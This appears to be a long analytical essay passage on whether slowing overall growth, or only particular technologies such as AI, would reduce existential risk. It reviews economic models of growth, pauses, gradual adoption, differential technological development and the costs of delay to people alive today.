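Charles Jones started from a different question in *Life and Growth* (2010), a draft of an article that appeared in 2016. He supposed that nearly all new ideas are beneficial but that a tiny share could cause massive loss of life, and asked whether people should ever decide that they are rich enough and stop taking that risk.

In the simplest version, each generation chooses its growth rate, and faster growth raises the chance of death. If γ is 0.5 and the danger is moderate, each generation chooses to become five times as rich as the one before and accepts a 33% chance of dying. Growth then continues until the catastrophe happens. If γ is 1 or more, extra years of life become more valuable compared with extra consumption as people get richer, so each generation chooses slower growth than the last, until growth stops and the danger disappears.

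A more detailed version separates ideas that raise consumption from ideas that save lives. In that version, concern for safety slows growth, for instance from 4% a year to 1%, but doesn't end it.

Jones (2023) applied the same reasoning to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Jones considered when people should stop using AI if it makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use.

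| γ | Years of AI-driven growth | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction that people accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly danger is 2% instead, people shouldn't use the AI at all in any of the three cases. Jones made up both figures for illustration. People might accept a much larger danger if AI also helps them live longer, because longer lives, unlike extra consumption, don't quickly lose their value as people get richer.

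Jones's argument and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument both rely on γ being high enough that rich people care more about safety than about consumption. For Jones, this is a reason to stop, because stopping ends the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that nuclear weapons and engineered viruses would still exist in a world that had stopped, so wealth should go into making them safer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat Jones's AI examples as cases where ζ is 1, so neither shows that speed is dangerous in itself. Someone who accepted Jones's assumptions would want to stop at a certain level of technology but wouldn't mind getting there quickly.

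### When safety keeps its own timetable

The argument that faster growth lowers the total risk depends on safety improving sooner when technology does. The argument fails in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own counterexample, where safety improves on a fixed schedule and faster growth makes survival impossible.

That example uses deliberately simple numbers, but the same problem occurs in the 65% simulation. Suppose technology leaps ten years ahead while the share of income that people give up for safety follows its old timetable. The hazard rate is then about 22% higher at every future date. Cumulative risk rises from 0.43 to 0.53, and the chance of survival falls from 65% to 59%. This loss of six percentage points is much larger than the gain of 0.7 percentage points when safety policy leaps ahead too.

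The loss is larger because the leap removes only ten years of danger, while the delay in safety policy makes all the following centuries more dangerous. If safety policy permanently lags behind technology by even a little over a year, the ten-year leap does more harm than good. The delay would do less damage if safety policy later caught up.

Slowing down can also help if people use the time to make technology safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the development of AI systems that outperform top human experts at nearly everything. It separates the state risk of operating the current AI model from the transition risk of developing a stronger one. Slowing down prolongs the state risk and does not by itself reduce the transition risk, so it helps only if safety research makes enough progress in the meantime.

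Gan's scenario uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's example, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if companies go at full speed for 18 months, which equals a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Gan estimates that the hazard would halve every 2.9 months if companies put all their computing power into safety research.

Suppose a pause begins while the current AI model has a 1% chance per month of causing a catastrophe. Each month of waiting adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard, so research has to reduce the remaining hazard of 1.39 by at least 0.7% a month to justify the pause. At that rate, research would halve the remaining hazard in about eight years. Gan estimates a rate more than 30 times as fast, so the pause would be justified even if that estimate were much too high.

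Gan also studies a plan in which a company first does only safety research, then develops its models at the old speed. Computing power keeps growing during the wait, so the company can later repeat the original schedule with a smaller share of its computers and use the rest for safety. The plan must keep the monthly danger near 1% and delay progress by at most a year. Even if the research is only just productive enough to meet both conditions, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%.

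These results concern one field, and nobody has measured how many catastrophes a given amount of safety research prevents. But the results show how a delay can reduce the total risk even though the world spends longer in danger. This can't happen in the simple model, because there the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology.

### Is a race a severe enough failure?

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth lowers the risk largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner, so they don't think their results are an argument against regulation. They also say that slowing technology could reduce cumulative risk if policy failed badly enough and for long enough.

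Actual policy seems far from the best. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend too little on preventing existential catastrophe even if one cares mainly about the present generation. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true figure is much higher, because regulations also have costs and many safety measures serve several purposes.

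A race is a different kind of failure from spending too little. The planner in the model may be impatient, but it governs everyone and has no rivals. It would have no reason to build nuclear weapons, so the model leaves out the rivalry behind much of today's danger. Greater wealth may not end this rivalry, because people who have little use for more goods may still fear being conquered.

Neglecting safety doesn't necessarily make acceleration harmful, though. Suppose governments gave humanity's survival half the weight that the planner does. With the simulation's numbers, the hazard rate would be about 1.7 times as high once they started to make sacrifices, but it would still fall as people got richer. Acceleration would still reduce the total risk, although that risk would be higher than under the planner at any speed.

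Acceleration is harmful only if governments neglect survival more as growth speeds up. When the speed doubles, the world spends half as long at each level, so the hazard rate at each level has to more than double to raise the total risk. In the model, this happens if the faster race cuts the weight governments give to survival to less than about 42% of what it was before. A race might do this, since each month spent on safety puts a government further behind when its rivals are growing faster, but nobody has measured the effect.

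Tan's race model is more extreme, because its governments completely ignore a catastrophe that will happen whoever goes first. If every government ignored catastrophe in this way forever, nobody would make any sacrifices for safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equation, the hazard rate would then keep rising with technology, so catastrophe would be certain at any speed, though slowing down would give people more time to live before it happened.

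The length of the race therefore matters a great deal. Suppose technology grows at 30% a year, governments take no precautions during the race, and they adopt the best policy as soon as it ends. If the race lasts ten years, it carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. Technology also advances so far that little risk remains afterwards, and humanity's overall chance of survival is above 90%, compared with 65% at 2% growth. If the race lasts 20 years, it carries a 51% chance of catastrophe, so acceleration lowers the overall chance of survival.

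This calculation leaves out any transition risk, so it favours speed. It also assumes that governments can make advanced technology safe as soon as they stop competing, although some of it might already be in use everywhere.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model competing firms and find that when the market is above a certain size, firms race to AGI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make a catastrophe more or less likely, depending on whether the market is above or below that size.

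### How much weight can the models bear?

Aschenbrenner first proposed the curve in 2019, as a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. His paper *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* models the risk as depending on how much the world consumes and how much it produces for safety. For moderate values of the parameters, the risk first rises and then falls. If the danger grows too strongly with the size of the economy, catastrophe may be unavoidable.

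Critics of that draft thought its main conclusions were fragile. The draft describes all dangers with one equation whose exponents never change, but the real danger depends on which technologies people invent and in what order. Advanced AI, for example, might make safety much cheaper or much more expensive, so an equation that fitted the past two centuries could fail in the next one. The critics were more confident in the narrower claim that richer people are willing to pay more for their own survival.

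The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the Kuznets curve is the best argument that today's danger is temporary, but doesn't find it convincing. According to *Summary*, an outline of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he objects that Aschenbrenner's model links risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks probably come from new technology. Consuming less wouldn't necessarily reduce those risks, since a country could stop buying luxuries and still build biological weapons.

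The 2024 version partly addresses this. The danger now depends directly on technology, and giving up consumption represents any costly way of reducing the danger, including bans. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this makes the model robust to Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft. But they still assume that sacrifices can reduce the danger faster than technology increases it. No historical evidence can establish that for technologies that don't exist yet.

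They defend the assumption partly by pointing out that if it is false, speed can't affect humanity's long-run survival, so someone choosing a growth rate could ignore that possibility and plan for the one in which the choice matters. This works only for someone who cares only whether catastrophe ever happens. Even if catastrophe is certain, it still matters whether it comes in 50 years or in 500.

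### The safest growth rate

In December 2025 Trammell and Aschenbrenner published a new version with a more qualified conclusion. They look for the growth rate that minimises risk, rather than asking whether acceleration lowers it. In the abstract, they describe this rate as "typically positive and may easily be high". Below it, faster growth improves both consumption and safety.

A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, explains why faster growth may lower total risk only up to a point. If the danger of new experiments rises more than proportionally with their pace, faster growth raises transition risk while it lowers state risk. The safest growth rate is then finite, but above zero as long as there is any state risk.

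A simple equation shows how this works. Let a be the yearly state risk, and let b × g^ζ be the yearly transition risk when technology grows at rate g. If both a and b stay constant, the total risk for a given amount of progress is proportional to

(a + b × g^ζ) / g

The world spends too long in its current danger if g is very small, but experiments come too fast if g is very large and ζ is above 1. When ζ is above 1, the total risk is lowest at g^ζ = a / (b × (ζ − 1)).

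The table starts from today's growth rate of about 2% and compares different assumptions about today's risks.

| Today's state risk compared with today's transition risk | ζ | Safest growth rate | Total risk at 30% growth compared with 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as large | 1.5 | 15% | 0.4 times |
| 10 times as large | 2 | 6% | 1.4 times |
| Equal | 1.5 | 3% | 2 times |
| Equal | 2 | 2% | 7.5 times |
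| A tenth as large | 1.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 times |
| A tenth as large | 2 | 0.6% | 14 times |

One can therefore consistently think that stagnation would be dangerous, that 3% growth would be safer than 2%, and that 30% growth would be much more dangerous than either. 2PM overlooks this upper limit when it concludes from the paper that growing faster is the way to escape risk.

Even 30% growth can be safer than today's rate if most of the danger comes from technologies that already exist and ζ isn't far above 1. Bostrom judged the risk of waiting for advanced AI to be small compared with the risk of the transition to it. If the same were true of technology in general, the last two rows would describe the world, and even 2% growth would be too fast.

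## Should the overall pace be slowed, or only particular technologies?

Even if the economy can grow too fast, governments don't have to slow all of it. Growth funds vaccines as well as weapons, so a general slowdown would delay both. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) nevertheless argued in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* that slower growth would probably improve humanity's chances of developing friendly AI (FAI).

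### Research that nobody can divide up

Friendly AI (FAI) is AI that is far more capable than people and has goals compatible with human survival. Yudkowsky expected the future to depend on whether somebody built it before somebody else built an equally powerful AI without such goals. He thought friendly AI would require a series of mathematical insights, each relying on the ones before. Unfriendly AI could come from many pieces that separate teams developed at the same time, and it would benefit more from computing power. Growth pays for more researchers and computers, so it would help work on unfriendly AI more.

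Suppose friendly AI takes 20 insights, which must come one after another, and each takes a year however many people work on it. Unfriendly AI takes 1,000 person-years of work, which can be divided among any number of people. If 40 people work on unfriendly AI, they need 25 years, and friendly AI arrives first. If a richer world employs 100 people, they finish in ten years, when the work on friendly AI is halfway done.

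Growth also brings more money for safety research, but Yudkowsky replied that it brings more money for AI research in general, most of which pushes towards unfriendly AI. He did not recommend trying to slow the world economy, because the effect would be tiny and many of the methods would be risky. He asked whether people who worry about AI should welcome or avoid chances to speed up growth.

One commenter gave a version of the argument that holds even if safety research is easy to divide. In the example, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and receives 10 a year, while friendly AI takes 2,000 and receives one. Unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years in a stagnant economy, but after about 36 if the economy and both kinds of research grow by 5% a year. In both cases, safety researchers have done only 100 of their 2,000 units when it arrives, but growth leaves less time for anything to change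 the ratio between the two kinds of research. To finish first, safety research would have to grow by about 5% a year in the stagnant economy and by about 17% a year in the growing one.

### Does growth favour the dangerous work?

Katja Grace thought Yudkowsky had the effect of growth backwards. If output grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several people would otherwise have done side by side, so no newcomer has to relearn everything. Growth therefore helps most with research that is hard to divide. The effect is like giving the researcher more time. A self-driving car, for instance, lets them work during their commute.

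This works only to the extent that growth saves researchers' time. If a mathematician already spends six hours of a ten-hour day thinking about the problem, removing every other task makes the work at most 1.7 times as fast. Money can increase the number of researchers by a much larger factor.

Paul Christiano made a broader objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Like Sandberg, he held that speeding up everything equally is neutral, so the effect depends on what speeds up less. The things he listed as speeding up less were mostly bad, including ageing, disease, natural disasters, wars and accidents. If the economy develops twice as fast but wars become only 1.5 times as frequent, there are 25% fewer wars before any given technology arrives. On this view, growth should help on balance, as long as people are mostly trying to do good things.

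The case against acceleration has the same structure, except that corrections are the slower part. Both arguments can be true at once, and neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky measured which effect is larger. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of growth leading to better decisions about AI. Christiano suggested that better education and public debate would make people more likely to delay a dangerous system. Yudkowsky answered that faster growth would also bring them to that decision sooner, with less time to think about it.

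Christiano also thought Yudkowsky's argument depended on too many uncertain claims, for example that a theory of stable goals will decide how AI turns out, and that a small change in today's growth noticeably affects how researchers divide their work. He gave the combination less than a 1% chance of being true. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. His own probabilities for the steps multiply to between 50% and 66%.

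Other commenters pointed out that the cause of a slowdown matters. A cold war might reduce growth while speeding up military research, which would be a bad combination. A richer society might also spend a larger share of its income on safety, because safety research is rarely profitable in the short term. The debate led Yudkowsky to doubt his conclusion, though not to reject it.

### When AI does the research

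In 2013 both sides were mainly thinking of human researchers. AI strengthens Yudkowsky's argument in one way, since a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once on work that is easy to divide. It also strengthens Grace's, because an AI system may complete a chain of reasoning faster than any person, and its work isn't limited to the length of a career.

If AI reduces the time for each of the 20 insights from a year to a month, the whole series takes 20 months. If people need another three months to check each insight before anyone can build on it, the series takes almost seven years. Ten thousand AI workers, each as productive as a person, would finish the 1,000 years of divisible work in five weeks.

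Much therefore depends on whether AI speeds up checking, and the evidence from 2026 is not encouraging. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled relies mostly on tasks with clear answers. A test can show whether a program runs, but not whether a model would behave well when nobody is watching. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have struggled to make their strongest models safe enough to release. None of this measures the speed of safety research, which may also have increased.

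The share of computing power that companies use for safety research may now matter more than the rate of economic growth. Gan estimates that the danger would halve every 2.9 months if companies put all their computing power into safety, which they could do at any rate of growth.

In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, recommended going very cautiously, and plausibly very slowly, around the point when AI could do all the intellectual work of AI researchers. He thought software might then improve ten times as fast, which would make training methods 10,000 times more efficient in a year, compared with about 2.5 times in a normal year. Models might acquire extremely dangerous abilities just as the methods for controlling them stopped working. Davidson didn't think this was certain, partly because experiments need computing time as well as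 ideas. Following his advice would affect a few companies, not the whole economy.

### Changing the order instead of the pace

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, instead of changing the overall pace. Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002. Nielsen (2024) gives the example of missile defence in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* The effect of a working shield would depend heavily on whether it came before or after several countries had large numbers of intercontinental missiles.

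This challenges the whole case against acceleration. Suppose a dangerous technology is 20 years away and the defence against it is 30 years away, with a 1% chance of catastrophe in each of the ten years between.

| Change | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years without defence | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 | 9.5% |
| Everything goes twice as fast | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 4.9% |
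| Everything goes half as fast | Year 40 | Year 60 | 20 | 18.1% |
| Only the defence speeds up, by half | Year 20 | Year 20 | 0 | 0% |

On one view, governments should focus on the order in which technologies arrive rather than on the growth rate. If the defence against a dangerous technology arrives before the technology itself, the world is safe however fast the economy grows, and if it arrives afterwards, slowing everything down only prolongs the dangerous period.

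The result changes if part of the work on the defence can't go faster. Suppose 12 of the defence's 30 years consist of safety trials and negotiations that take the same time at any growth rate. If everything else goes twice as fast, the danger arrives in year 10 and the defence in year 21, so the chance of catastrophe rises to 10.4%. If everything else goes half as fast, the gap shrinks to eight years and the chance falls to 7.7%. The overall pace matters because it can change which arrives first, or the gap between them.

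People may also be unable to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who said in 1955 that nobody can separate harmful techniques from useful ones. Brain implants, for instance, might help people keep up with a hostile AI but also give others new ways to cause harm. Nielsen adds that some dangers might have no workable defence, in which case the only protection would be to avoid the research that leads to them.

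In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) applies a similar objection to AI. A commenter suggested speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down general language models. Barnett answered that general systems will do far more for health because medicine depends on the rest of the economy. More medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI scanners, since these needed an industry that could produce large amounts of liquid helium. Barnett concludes that general AI agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, so removing the danger would also remove some of the benefit.

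This is a serious problem for dividing AI into safe and unsafe kinds, but it matters less for technologies with a narrow purpose. Better masks and waste-water testing for new diseases give very little help to someone who wants to spread a disease.

### Steering takes time too

To develop a defence before a danger arrives, somebody has to recognise the danger in advance. Governments then have to agree on what to do, find the money and hire the researchers. Faster progress gives them less warning, as it does lawmakers, so the danger may arrive before work on the defence has begun.

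Acceleration can make differential development harder, even if only the order in which technologies arrive matters in the end. Von Neumann thought the crisis of his time came from the speed of progress. He expected no general solution, only a long series of small, correct decisions, each of which takes time.

Countries need much less agreement to speed up defences than to slow down dangerous technologies. A country can pay for better vaccines without asking its rivals, and it benefits even if they do nothing. But it gains little from giving up a dangerous technology if its rivals carry on. When time is short, governments will probably find it easier to fund defences than to negotiate limits on dangerous technologies.

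### Learning before it is too late to go back

Economists have a separate case for introducing new technologies gradually. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that makes every industry grow faster but might turn out to be harmful. If it does, some of the industries using it can't stop. Waiting delays the extra growth, but each year without a disaster makes a later one less likely. In the model, an industry should switch once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology.

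The example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster ever happens. If one does, it comes after 20 years on average, half the industries using the new technology cannot switch away from it, and the yearly damage is between one and five times what they produce. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The table applies the formula to two growth rates for the new technology.

| Years after the technology appears | Remaining chance of a disaster | Industries that should use it if it improves by 2.6% a year | Industries that should use it if it improves by 3.8% a year |
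|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

Acemoglu and Lensman were surprised to find that a faster-growing technology can justify slower adoption. They assume that a technology does more damage as it becomes more capable, and they discount future losses by 4% a year. A loss that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year is worth about $71 today, but one that grows by 3.8% is worth $500. Most of the benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. If the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

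The calculation works only if the technology grows more slowly than the discount rate, so it doesn't cover growth of 30% a year. It also assumes that people learn about the harm at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of work by the economist Joshua Gans, disputes this for some harms. Nobody can easily tell whether AI will replace workers, for example, until companies use it. For such harms, slowing AI down makes little sense unless companies can't reverse its introduction later.

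In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies adopt a new technology such as AI too quickly because other people suffer part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great harm to democracy, so it would be among the first to adopt AI when it should be among the last. A single tax on all uses of AI would delay adoption without correcting that order. Setting a different tax for each industry could correct it, as could a temporary ban in the industries where AI might do the most harm.

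### Spreading the cost of disruption

Workers who lose their jobs to machines also have a reason to want gradual change. In the United States, people who held routine jobs in 1985 earned 16% less by 2007 than similar workers in other occupations. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) estimates that only 2.7% of these workers moved to unaffected jobs each year. At that rate, about a quarter have moved after ten years and a little over half after 30, so a later fall in wages hurts fewer people.

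By one calculation, the American government should have taxed this kind of automation at 7.5% to 10% between 1985 and 1995, then gradually cut the tax to about 1% by 2020. Automation made the affected workers 1% to 3% worse off over their lifetimes, and the tax would have prevented the whole loss.

But Lehr and Restrepo found no benefit from slowing technological progress itself. Suppose 100 machines would each bring a gain, with the gains spread evenly between $0 and $100. A tax of $10 per machine stops the use of the ten least useful ones, which would have brought an average gain of $5 each, so society loses $50. The other 90 raise $900 in tax, which the government can pay out to people. If worse technology instead makes each machine cost $10 more, the same ten become unprofitable and society loses the $900 as well. A tax on automation can therefore protect workers at a much lower cost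 than slowing invention.

Beraja and Zorzi (2023), in *Inefficient Automation*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on fairness. Displaced workers find new work slowly and can borrow little in the meantime, so they care more about the next few years than companies investing in machines do. Companies therefore automate too much, and a tax can correct this.

Neither argument for gradual adoption concerns extinction. Lehr and Restrepo study lost income. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage as lost output and acknowledge in a footnote that this may not be appropriate for existential risk. The case for waiting may be stronger when a mistake would be fatal, but we can't use their figures of 40 to 60 years to work out how long to wait then.

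### What delay costs people alive today

Barnett supports faster AI development because it could benefit people now alive, mainly through better medicine and higher incomes. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. He estimates that nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved would die during the longer delay.

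That seems too high, since Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 620 million in ten years. Barnett's comparison still holds, because one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive, far fewer than 620 million. If advanced AI immediately ended all other deaths, a year's delay would have to lower extinction risk by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many living people as would die because of it. If AI prevented only half of those deaths, 0.4 points would be enough.

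Counting future generations would justify much longer delays, since extinction would prevent all of them from living. Barnett rejects this argument because an AI that destroyed humanity might build its own civilisation, so the universe would still be inhabited, and because nobody can reliably predict how a policy will affect the distant future. The possibility of an AI civilisation may affect how bad human extinction would be, but not how likely it is. A commenter also objected that such a civilisation might use its resources in ways we would find terrible.

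Barnett also argues that delay wouldn't make AI much safer. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics became safe because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them. These examples are good evidence about faults that people survive, but they can't apply to a fault that kills everyone. Another commenter pointed out that learning from experience is also harder when the technology changes very quickly.

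### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only people already alive and assumes they have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise that average to 1,400 years, but a failure would kill everyone immediately. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase average life expectancy as long as the chance of failure was below 97%.

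People can also wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Let p be the chance of failure today, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the current yearly death rate and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. Here m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If the chance of failure starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the best wait is 9.4 years. If it starts at 20% instead, the best wait is only eight months.

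In both cases, the launch happens when it has about a 19% chance of killing everyone. At that point, another year of research would lower the chance by about two percentage points, but about 2% of the people who would have benefited would die during that year.

This result depends heavily on whose lives count. Suppose we care only about whether humanity survives, and dangers other than AI add 0.1% a year to the risk of extinction. The extinction rate then replaces the death rate in the calculation. If the chance of failure starts at 50%, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to about 38, by which time the chance is below 1%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could still rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

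Bostrom also considers what happens if safety research goes fastest once researchers can test the finished system. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that the calculations don't support any particular policy by themselves, and that a full judgement would have to include other considerations, such as future generations.

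Slowing general growth would also leave people poorer, and poor countries would suffer most. If annual growth fell from 2% to 1% for 50 years, people would end up 39% poorer than they would have been.

### What each policy would slow

Policies to slow things down differ mainly in scope. The table shows which premise of the case against acceleration each policy addresses.

| What the policy slows | Example | Premise it answers | Who has to agree |
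|---|---|---|---|
| General growth | A higher tax on all investment | Activity accelerates | Every large economy |
| AI development | A limit on computing power for improving models | AI speeds up the rest of the economy, and competition rewards the fastest | The leading AI companies and their governments |
| Deployment in critical sectors | No AI control of power grids until it passes long trials | Correction does not keep pace | Each country for itself |
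| Single transactions | A fixed delay before certain trades or orders go through | Competition rewards the fastest | The regulator of each market |

The remaining premise is that a country loses more by leaving the race as growth rises. A general slowdown would reduce this problem if every country took part, but a country that slowed down alone would worsen its position. If it grew at 1% a year while a rival that started at the same size grew at 2%, the rival's economy would be 1.6 times as large after 50 years. The slower country would also have less money for vaccines and safety research, and would still have its existing weapons.

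Limits on AI development are better targeted, since AI is the most likely cause of a general acceleration. Bostrom compares several ways to pause. A company ahead of its rivals can use its lead for extra safety work. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up, but current leads last only a few months. A government can impose a longer pause, though it might exempt the military or leave the pause in place too long. An international ban could stop rivals from overtaking, but it would need strict inspections to prevent secret programmes and might become permanent.

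A pause can also end in a sudden jump. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold a year. If that growth continued while companies stopped training larger models for two years, the companies could use a hundred times as much effective computing power when the pause ended. To prevent this, the pause would also have to cover chips and research on algorithms.

Restrictions on deployment, such as Acemoglu and Lensman's temporary bans, give regulators time to learn. One country can introduce them without waiting for others, and the cost is limited. If industries that make up a tenth of the economy each give up a 30% gain in productivity, national output is about 3% lower than it would have been. Governments could also pursue differential development, which addresses the same concern by speeding up correction. But a ban on AI in hospitals or power grids doesn't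 stop a company from using its best models to build better ones, which is where Davidson expected the most dangerous acceleration.

Delaying individual transactions would disrupt the economy least. Auctions on stock exchanges would make a tiny speed advantage almost worthless without slowing innovation. Delays could also apply to a few decisions with much higher stakes. Suppliers of synthetic DNA could hold every order for two days while they check it for dangerous viruses, which would barely delay a vaccine laboratory. Nuclear powers could agree on procedures that give leaders hours to decide instead of minutes. Such delays work only where regulators know in advance which transactions are dangerous, and developing a new kind of weapon may not involve any of those transactions.
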